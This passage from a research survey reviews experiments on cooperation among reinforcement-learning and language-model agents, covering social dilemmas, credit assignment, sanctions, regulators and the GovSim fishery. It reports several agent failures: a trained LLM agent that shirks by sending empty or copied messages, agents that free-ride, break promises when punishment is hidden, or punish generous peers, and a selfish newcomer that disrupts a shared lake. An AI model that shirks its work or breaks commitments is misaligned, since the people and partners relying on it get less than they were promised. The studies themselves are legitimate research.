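The guilt penalty is small at each step but adds up over time. Because agents eat at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of reward that fade over time, and apply the penalty at every step. If the totals fade by 5 per cent per step, an agent that eats an apple and moves further ahead of everyone loses 0.05 points at first and 1 point in total, which cancels the reward for eating it.

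Envy and guilt had opposite effects in the two games:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents dislike being ahead | Large improvement; two agents do most of the cleaning | Small improvement |
| Agents dislike being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one such agent |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns by trial and error that it can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat. An envious agent can fine the harvesters, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

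In Harvest, a guilty agent has to refrain from eating certain apples at certain moments rather than discover a particular job, and its guilt is a poor guide to which apples to leave. A fine works better because it penalizes the greedy agent at the moment of overeating. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the feelings of guilt or envy, which suggests that these feelings helped mainly by giving agents an early signal of distant consequences.

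Envy also gives an agent a reason to punish, which avoids the second-order free-riding that undermined Axelrod's norm. With α = 5, an envious agent loses 12.5 points at every step when a rival is ten apples ahead, far more than the single point it loses by fining the rival. This is why one envious agent could protect the orchard when one restrained agent in Guo's experiment could not. But the fines used up much of what the group gained by preserving its apples.

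Guilty agents avoid this waste, but selfish agents can exploit them, so guilt works only if most of the group has it. An owner who wants apples has little reason to build guilt into an agent that will meet selfish ones. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) made cooperative agents harder to exploit by rewarding four of five agents for being as helpful as the fifth, which remained selfish. The selfish agent learned to behave better because the others soon copied its bad behaviour. When it continued training without the imitators, it went back to free-riding.

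### Altruism combined with fairness

An agent that only dislikes inequality is satisfied if everyone is equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore added a direct interest in the other agent's reward. For two agents, the utility is:

U = (a × own<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a) × other<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

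A lower a makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ makes it care more about equality. In Cleanup, a was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2. With these values, if two agents share 10 apples equally, each has a utility of 5. If one takes all 10, its utility is about 0.02, and the agent with nothing has a utility of about 1.7.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time.

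| What the agents value | Runs in which both cleaned | Points per game, both agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 120 |
| Average reward of the pair | 0 of 10 | 180 |
| Own reward, with a dislike of inequality | 2 of 10 | 140 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 310 |

The combination also did best in Harvest, though each method had only one run there. It is unclear how well the result carries over to larger groups, because with two agents each can easily see who is responsible for a dirty river.

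Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, tested a related idea with seven agents. Each agent maximizes the logarithm of its own expected reward, plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' rewards. Here α measures altruism, not envy. The logarithms make an extra apple count more for an agent that has few. It counts about eight times as much for an agent with 2 apples as for one with 20.

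How much altruism an agent needs depends on the temptation to defect. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate, while a lone defector earns 5 and its victim 1. Mutual cooperation is stable if

(1 + α) × log 3 ≥ log 5 + α × log 1

which requires α to be at least 0.46. An agent then has to give the other's reward almost half the weight of its own.

In Cleanup, Xu and colleagues first set α to 1, so that all seven agents had the same goal. The agents collected about 120 apples per game, compared with about 40 when each maximized the plain sum of rewards. In a further test, agents with α = 0.7 did best, and those with α = 1, which cared about others as much as themselves, did worst. The games lasted only 100 steps, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples.

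### Shared rewards and lazy agents

Giving every agent the group's total reward removes the social dilemma, but it also rewards each agent for things it had no part in. This helps explain why agents trained to maximize that total collect so few apples.

Suppose four agents collect 40 apples while a fifth stands still. All five receive 40 points, so training makes the fifth more likely to stand still again. It would receive more if it helped, but this is hard to learn when the other four are also changing their behaviour and the total varies for many other reasons. Researchers call this a lazy agent. Unlike a free-rider, it gains nothing by being idle and has simply failed to learn that it could be useful.

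In Xu's experiment with the summed reward, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. In Wei's experiment, one of the two agents did all the cleaning in every run with a shared reward. Eccles and colleagues add that selfish newcomers can exploit a team trained this way, and that agents often have no access to one another's rewards.

The remedy is to work out how much each agent contributed, which is credit assignment between agents instead of over time. A simple method is to compare the actual result with what would have happened without a given agent. If the team collects 50 apples and would have collected 20 without the cleaner, the cleaner gets credit for 30.

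This method can fail when agents can replace one another. Suppose either of two cleaners could have kept the river clean alone. Removing one makes no difference, so both get zero credit and may stop cleaning. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. If a clean river is worth 40 apples, the first cleaner to arrive adds 40 and the second adds nothing, so each gets credit for 20. But the number of possible teams doubles with every additional agent, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

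### Lazy agents in teams of language models

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in teams of two language models that solve mathematical problems. The agents take turns, one planning and checking progress and the other carrying out the steps. An existing training method, ReMA, rewards both according to the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an agent contributed by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and checking how much this changed what came next. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the influence of the agent that was supposed to do the calculations fell almost to zero. That agent often returned an empty message or repeated what the planner had written, leaving the planner to solve the problem alone.

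The effect on accuracy seemed small at first. The untrained team solved 75.0 per cent of 500 problems and the trained team 74.4 per cent, or three fewer. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised the trained team's score to 75.6 per cent. The comparison with a single trained agent is more informative. The table gives average scores on seven mathematical tests for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

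| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents trained with Zhang's method | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the laziness to the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both lead to the right answer, each turn gets half the credit in the first and a quarter in the second. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training favours them. This part of the laziness is an unintended effect of the formula and doesn't come from conflicting interests.

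Their method removes the division, gives each agent credit for its influence on the next step, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. In tests on the smaller model, leaving out any one of these changes lowered the scores. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because a misleading message also changes what the partner writes, so the agents still receive a reward for the final answer.

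Later work has produced mixed results. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) assigns credit by comparing the team's result with its result when one agent is absent. This often improved the mathematical reasoning of two-agent teams, but the gains varied between models and tests. *COSAC* (2026) trained four very small models to agree on the right answers to ten science questions. Giving each agent separate credit raised the team's final reward from 0.84 to 0.91, but it improved the final result under only some reward schemes.

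These methods mostly give credit to whole agents or turns. Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found only one that explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

### Learning what others punish

Shared rewards, guilt and altruism all require agents to know what the others earn. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues assume only that everyone can see who punishes whom. Their example is a database in which self-driving cars record every time one driver honks at another.

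Each of their agents has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether one agent will punish another when it has the chance. The classifier learns from all such situations in the group. On top of its ordinary reward, the agent receives a bonus for punishing someone the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty, normally twice as large, for punishing anyone else. As with envy, the agent has its own reason to punish, so it won't leave punishing to others.

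The punishment is a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last cleaned or planted and can turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent has probably been free-riding.

In a variant of Cleanup, the river contained two kinds of pollution. Apples grew only if the agents cleaned one kind more than the other, so they had to agree on which kind to clean as well as clean it. Over ten runs, agents with the classifier were better than ordinary learners at settling on one kind. They also earned more reward, even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. They used the punishment beam more often than ordinary learners, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished.

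In the second game, 16 agents planted red, green and blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. Agents with the classifier again coordinated better and earned more on average over 20 runs.

Some groups, however, settled on blue. A berry is worth 1 point, or 2 points if it is the agent's favourite, so if every agent eats one berry, a red or green field yields 24 points and a blue one only 16. Changing from blue to red would benefit half the agents and harm none. But if agents happen to plant blue and punish free-riders early on, their classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved. An agent that plants red then risks punishment, and other agents earn a bonus for punishing it. The design does not check whether a norm is good for the group.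 Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might adopt only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose early in training and then fell. One possible reason, similar to the weakness in Axelrod's game, is that once a norm has suppressed some behaviour, there are no new examples of anyone punishing it, and the classifier may stop predicting that the group disapproves. But freezing the classifier may make a bad norm harder to correct.

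When agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, they did better than ordinary learners but worse than they did with public records. The agents also depend on visible cues such as colour, so a norm against something that leaves no visible trace would be much harder for them to learn.

### A regulator that learns

A designer can have a separate agent make the norms instead of letting them emerge. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman consider systems in which the designer can't assume that agents are well-meaning and doesn't want them to punish one another. A regulator sets a limit on consumption and a fine for exceeding it. Both the regulator and the agents learn by trial and error.

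Their game is simpler than Harvest and has no grid. Five players take turns drawing up to 1,500 units each from a common stock. After each round, a stock of R units grows by 0.3 × R × (1 − R/50,000). Growth is fastest at 25,000 units, when the stock gains 3,750 per round. If the players start from there and always take the maximum, they empty the stock in the fifth round, after collecting about 34,500 units in total. If they each take 730 units per round, they can continue for all 200 rounds and collect 730,000.

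The regulator sees how much of the stock is left and how quickly it has been recovering, then adjusts the limit and the size of the fine. Its reward is the players' total consumption. Cheang and colleagues varied how often the regulator could act during a 1,000-turn game and ran each setting ten times.

| Turns between updates | Updates per full game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | Highest consumption, about 600,000 units, but later fell by about a third |
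| 100 | 10 | Reached a high level and was more stable |
| 200 | 5 | Did not settle at the same level |
| 500 | 2 | Never reached that level |

At its best, the regulator achieved about four fifths of what was possible. Frequent updates let it react before the stock collapsed. But a regulator that acts more often also gets more practice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better regulation and how much from faster learning. Cheang and colleagues suspect that the later fall with 50-turn updates came from a training problem, not from changing the rules too often.

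In a second experiment, they fixed the severity of the fine and let the regulator set only the limit. The harsher fines, with multipliers of 2 and 3, led to higher consumption than those with 0.5 and 1. Letting the regulator choose the severity brought no noticeable advantage. They did not test multipliers above 3, so the results don't show at what point a fine becomes too harsh.

The system in this game fines violations automatically, so the harsher fines never hit a player by mistake and nobody pays for inspections, unlike in Pitt's resource pool. The five players also learned a single shared policy. A regulator would have a harder job if the agents had different owners and some of them looked for ways around its limit.

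## Language models in a public goods game with punishment

In the regulator experiment above, the system collected every fine and no player had to pay for enforcement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left enforcement to the players. In each round, their language model agents chose whether to join a group that allowed punishment, and any agent that punished another had to pay to do so.

The design comes from an experiment with human participants by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). They at first preferred a group without sanctions but gradually moved to one with sanctions, and about 93 per cent of participants were in that group in the final rounds.

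### Two groups to choose from

Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, each with three steps:

1. Every agent joins either the group with sanctions or the group without.
2. Every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its own group's pool. The pool works as in the first section, with the same multiplier of 1.6, but only the group's own members share it.
3. Every agent has 20 further tokens. In the group with sanctions, members see what the others contributed and can spend these tokens on one another. A token spent on punishment takes three from its target, and a token spent on reward gives the target one.

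Agents keep whatever they don't spend. If all seven join the same group, contribute all of their first 20 tokens and spend none of their second 20, each ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

As in the basic game, a lone free-rider among six contributors gains 15.4 tokens by not contributing. If each contributor spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. If only five of them punish it, the free-rider loses 15 tokens and is still slightly better off than if it had contributed.

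Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, while each punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. The average payoff per round is therefore:

40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average number of punishment tokens spent

The instructions explain the rules but don't give the agents a goal. Agents remember their own last five rounds and see what the others did. The others' identity numbers change every round, so no agent can build a reputation or retaliate against a particular player for earlier rounds.

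### Who contributed and who punished

In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. The last column, calculated with the formula above, estimates how much punishment cost the average agent per round.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding choices | Time in group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
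| People (2006) | 18.3 | near 0% at the end | 93% at the end | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
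| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

Llama's agents contributed about as much as people did, but they rewarded more often than they punished, as did every other model's agents, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished and earned the most, even though they contributed five tokens less per round than Llama's.

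Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence. The experiment can't settle this, because the most cooperative groups had no free-riders to deter. A group of copies of one generous model could keep cooperating with rewards alone, and we don't know how the group would treat a selfish newcomer.

### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, struggle to cooperate. The clearest case is o1-mini, whose contributions eventually fell to zero. In the group without sanctions, one of its agents correctly explained that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff.

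A Llama agent also justified contributing all 20 tokens partly by claiming that this would raise its own payoff. With seven members, each token returns only 0.23 to the giver, so the claim is wrong unless rewards from the others make up the difference. Some of the cooperation in the table may therefore come from miscalculated payoffs rather than goodwill.

But the models compared differ in size and training as well as in how much they reason, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI. Comparing o3-mini at its three reasoning effort settings is a closer test, because only the effort changes. Contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which is the opposite of what the headline result would lead us to expect.

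As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, its agents contributed more but also destroyed more tokens through punishment, and average payoffs fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens. The last figure is below what the agents would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Despite the rise in contributions, agents at the highest setting free-rode in 30 per cent of their choices.

Each model had only five runs, except o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one each, so the last step in this trend could be chance. The average also describes o1-mini's agents poorly, because they mostly gave either very little or a great deal (mean 5.4 tokens, standard deviation 8.2).

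In this experiment, o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode far more than the four conventional models. A study by Li and Shirado (2025) also found more free-riding among reasoning models. However, this experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

### When the option to punish lowers contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, both when agents could punish each other and when they couldn't, a comparison the experiment above lacks. Groups of four played ten rounds. Where punishment was allowed, an agent could pay one token to take three from another. Teo also compared the models with people who had played the same game.

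The targeting columns show how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means the group punished its generous members more than its selfish ones.

| Player | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting, all rounds | Targeting, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
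| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered those of every model. People's contributions had more room to rise, since without punishment they had almost stopped contributing by the end. But the largest model gave only 8 tokens without punishment, and its contributions still did not rise when punishment was available.

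Three of the six models punished generous agents more than selfish ones. Researchers call this antisocial punishment. It also occurs among people, more in some societies than in others. In people, it can be revenge by punished free-riders against the contributors they hold responsible.

Teo argues that these agents react by reflex to whoever contributes most conspicuously, rather than taking revenge. How much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it dealt out in the next. In two of the three models, the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had punished another.

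The third model, Qwen with 7 billion parameters, does not fit this account. It punished low contributors in the first round and began punishing generous ones only later. The measure also shifted when Teo changed the wording of the instructions, so Teo treats the antisocial pattern as a finding that still needs replication.

Bad targeting also can't be the whole reason punishment failed. The largest model punished the right agents, but contributions still didn't rise. In the 3-billion-parameter model, punishment was unrelated to contributions, and the drop was the biggest.

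A more general explanation is that these agents hardly adjust to what happens in the game, and punishment deters only agents that change their behaviour when the consequences change. People who play without punishment cut their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round as they see others holding back, whereas the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

Calling the sanction a deduction, a fee or an assignment of points instead of a "punishment" made no consistent difference to how much the models used it. Teo's program recorded any reply it could not parse as a decision not to punish, so the models may have punished more than it recorded.

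*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar reversal across eleven models. Agents paid to punish in a median of 97 per cent of runs, and contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84). Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether punishment discouraged contributors or falling contributions provoked punishment.

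### Giving one agent the power to punish

A group can settle who should punish by giving the job to one member. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to a public goods game with five agents, each instructed to maximize its own earnings. The manager sees every contribution. It can spend up to ten tokens on punishment, each of which takes three from the target, and up to ten more on rewards, each of which gives the recipient three. The manager pays for both out of its own earnings.

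In this game, an agent that contributes nothing gains 13.6 tokens compared with one that contributes all 20. Five punishment tokens cancel this gain, so the manager can deter two free-riders per round but not three.

Without a manager, copies of Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 per cent of their choices, and copies of Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok's figure rose to 100 per cent and Qwen's to between 56 and 76 per cent. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement led the defecting models to cooperate.

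But only the agents with a manager could send one another messages. In a separate test with messages and no manager, Grok reached 95 per cent and Qwen 62 per cent, so most of the improvement may have come from the messages.

The results also vary widely between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of its choices in one test without messages or a manager, but in 55.5 per cent in another test under the same conditions. Each setup had five trials, and Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of variation. They also count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100 per cent for cooperation while contributing only half its tokens.

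Mixed groups provide better evidence of the manager's effect, because their agents could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by half a percentage point in the only mix without Qwen. When Qwen and Grok were in the same group, both drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. Four Claude agents, however, kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager.

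Some models broke their promises slightly more often when punishments were hidden, though the differences are small enough to be chance. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok always contributed roughly what they had promised. When the manager punished anonymously, they broke between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent of their promises. Qwen broke about 21 per cent in both cases.

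### Sanctions in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares punishment with other ways to keep agents honest. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so they had to trade. An agent could cheat by taking what its partner offered and delivering nothing. Every 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

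| Arrangement | Honest agents' average earnings over 200 rounds | First 50 rounds, before any cheating programs |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator can carry out trades | 1,556 | 359 |
| Agents can change trading partners | 1,352 | 339 |
| A regulator fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 | 318 |
| Messages only | 1,209 | 318 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 | 271 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | 283 |
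| Complaints to a court, for a fee | 852 | 206 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 | 189 |

Punishment by fellow traders performed worst, well below having no mechanism. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding. That can explain why sanctions failed to help, but it doesn't explain the harm, because agents who left the option unused should have earned about as much as they did with messages only.

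They were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, when there were no cheating programs to punish. Perhaps the honest agents punished one another, or the extra option distracted them from trading. The gap could also be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once.

The mediator works by regimentation. If both partners hand a trade over to it, neither can cheat, so nobody has to detect or punish cheating. It also charges no fee, though few real mediators could work for free.

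When agents design their own rules, they also seem to prefer that someone else do the punishing. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of model agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties but always left the simulation or an overseer to impose them. They never suggested that an agent should pay to punish another, although an evolutionary search for rules produced such a rule. The agents' choice is sensible if oversight is free.

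### Contributing when there is nothing to gain

Most of the models in these punishment experiments were no longer new by late 2026. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in a game without punishment. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise 120 units between them. Each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out all their savings with probability p.

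A player that pays an equal share of the target keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying therefore leaves the group better off on average only if p is above one half. At a risk of 10 per cent, paying nothing leaves each player with an expected 36 units instead of 20, and at zero risk paying has no benefit.

| Average total payment by six copies of a model | 10% and 90% risk combined | No risk | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, selfish goal stated |
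|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models paid about as much when there was no risk of disaster as they did at any other risk level. A cautious player might pay when the risk is 10 per cent, but neither caution nor concern for the group can justify paying when the risk is zero.

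The original instructions named the game, referred to a "climate account" and said that the group must reach the target. Removing this language changed little. When the instructions said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less at low risk than at high risk (7.7 units compared with 20.1).

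In a separate conversation, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff at each level of risk, but they kept paying the same amount in the game. So a model that passes a test on the rules may still not act on them.

A fixed habit can work well for a group but fail when one member departs from it. Groups of Gemini agents always reached the target, usually with nothing to spare. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six agents with Qwen3-235B, which tends to contribute nothing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than they needed to and could make up for the shortfall.

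### Do the models just recognise the game?

Anagnou and Salge object that a language model in an experiment of this kind may reproduce what has been written about the game, in which case the results reflect memorized text rather than how the model tends to treat others. The instructions in Guzman Piedrahita's experiment begin by telling the agent that it is taking part in a public goods game, which probably appears many times in its training data. Llama might then be imitating the human participants in such experiments, and o1-mini might be imitating the selfish player of economic theory.

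Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested this by disguising the game as a community project, with "investments" instead of contributions and an "Accountable" group instead of a sanctioning one. Llama's contributions hardly changed. Free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of o1-mini's choices, although this was a single run. The wording seems to have affected o1-mini, but a gap between the two models remained.

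In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran repeated games, including a three-player public goods game, in English and Vietnamese. Changing the language sometimes affected play as much as changing the model. An agent that chose its best move from the payoffs alone would play the same way in both languages.

Agents may also recognise a game despite its disguise. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle in which people want to visit a bar only if it isn't crowded. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change what the agents did, but they may have recognised the problem from its structure. The community project likewise kept the original game's payoff formula and numbers.

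A stronger test changes the rules so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. The zero-risk game does this, and four of five models gave the familiar answer anyway. Teo ran a similar test by changing whether the model knew when the game would end. In theory, selfish players can sustain cooperation if the game may always continue. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to contribute in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The largest Qwen 2.5 model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no announced end. But when Teo told it that a round was the last, it almost always contributed as usual. The model seems to have learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation without applying the argument that connects them.

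These results suggest that habit explains more of the models' play than calculation does, at least for the smaller and cheaper models in these tests. They don't show where the habit comes from. The models may be recalling textbook games, but training to be helpful might also teach a model to contribute its share unless told otherwise. In Teo's experiments, models with such training started out more generous than versions without it.

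Whether free-riding comes from memory makes little difference to the group it affects. The objection matters more for predicting what agents will do in situations that don't look like a game, such as the overloaded data service in the first section, where no instructions list the payoffs. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing how models handle the same dilemma with and without explicit payoffs. They also advise researchers to measure what agents do after a sanction rather than what they say, since a model may apologise, promise to change and then carry on as before.

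## Language model agents sharing a fishery

Overfishing in one round also harms later rounds, unlike a bad round in most of the public goods games of the previous section. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake for twelve months and must decide among themselves how much to catch.

### The original GovSim

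The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit. If less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

The five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, because the remaining 50 double to 100. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. Taking 60 tons again the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents then empty the lake in the third month. Taking 10 tons a month gives each agent 120 tons over the year, compared with 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

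Piatti and colleagues ran this game with 15 models, along with two mathematically identical versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53.3 per cent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent, but most models never did. Many used up the stock in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other.

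Conversation helped limit overuse among the models that could sustain the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, agents overused the stock by 22 per cent.

Another experiment applied a question from moral philosophy, "What if everyone did this?", by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. The sentence warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups given this warning survived four months longer on average. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents would otherwise have had to calculate. In separate tests, models that were better at calculating this limit kept the resource going longer. The improvement may therefore be due as much to the number as to the moral question.

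A single selfish newcomer could disrupt even a group that had learned restraint. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a catch limit, then added a fifth told to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the average catch per agent almost halved. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

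Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery game with three runs per setup and found the same pattern. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all twelve months in every run, while runs with the smaller models collapsed within two. With the added sentence, GPT-3.5 lasted twelve months instead of one. The sentence even helped GPT-4o's agents, who had never endangered the lake, by raising their catch from 71 to 116 tons each, out of a possible 120. This again suggests that the number itself was useful.

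Curvo and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Copies of GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in the first month when they fished only with each other, cut their catches after talking to more careful partners. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, every run lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three did, because the damage from the first month was already too great. Careful partners did not always prevent collapse even when there was only one GPT-4o-mini agent. In a group with four copies of GPT-4-turbo, the fishery collapsed in about four months.

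The scenario's framing also affected the results. Nearly every model succeeded when the shared resource was household trash that the agents had to clear away, even though the underlying mathematics was the same. Some groups discussed taking turns, which none did in the fishing scenario.

### Laws written as programs

The agents in these experiments could agree on a limit but could not make it binding. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added that ability in a new version called GovSim-SelfGovern.

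After each harvest, the agents discuss the state of the lake, and each may write one law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, move resources between members' accounts and a shared treasury, change the penalty for overfishing, or remove members from the fishery. A checker runs the program on a copy of the fishery and rejects any law that creates resources out of nothing or sets a member's limit so low that the member must starve. The author gets up to two chances to repair a rejected law. The others then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the members repeal it.

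The members choose their own rules, as in the communities Ostrom studied, but no member has to give up anything to punish another. Unless a law changes the penalty, the system confiscates everything a member catches above the limit.

Each member needs seven fish per round. One that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm set three levels of scarcity, each over twelve rounds:

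| Level | Most the lake can hold | Sustainable catch per round | Need of five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | Falls from 50 to 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | Falls from 50 to 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage, so all five can survive if they plan ahead. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can eventually feed only four. If the five shared equally, each would get 5.6 fish and all would starve.

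Eight models played five runs at each level, with and without the power to make laws. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved.

| Level | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance could be due to chance. If laws had no effect, a single comparison would show a difference this large about 3.5 per cent of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to about 21 per cent. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and one, Mistral Small 4, did worse.

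### Expulsions that fail at the vote

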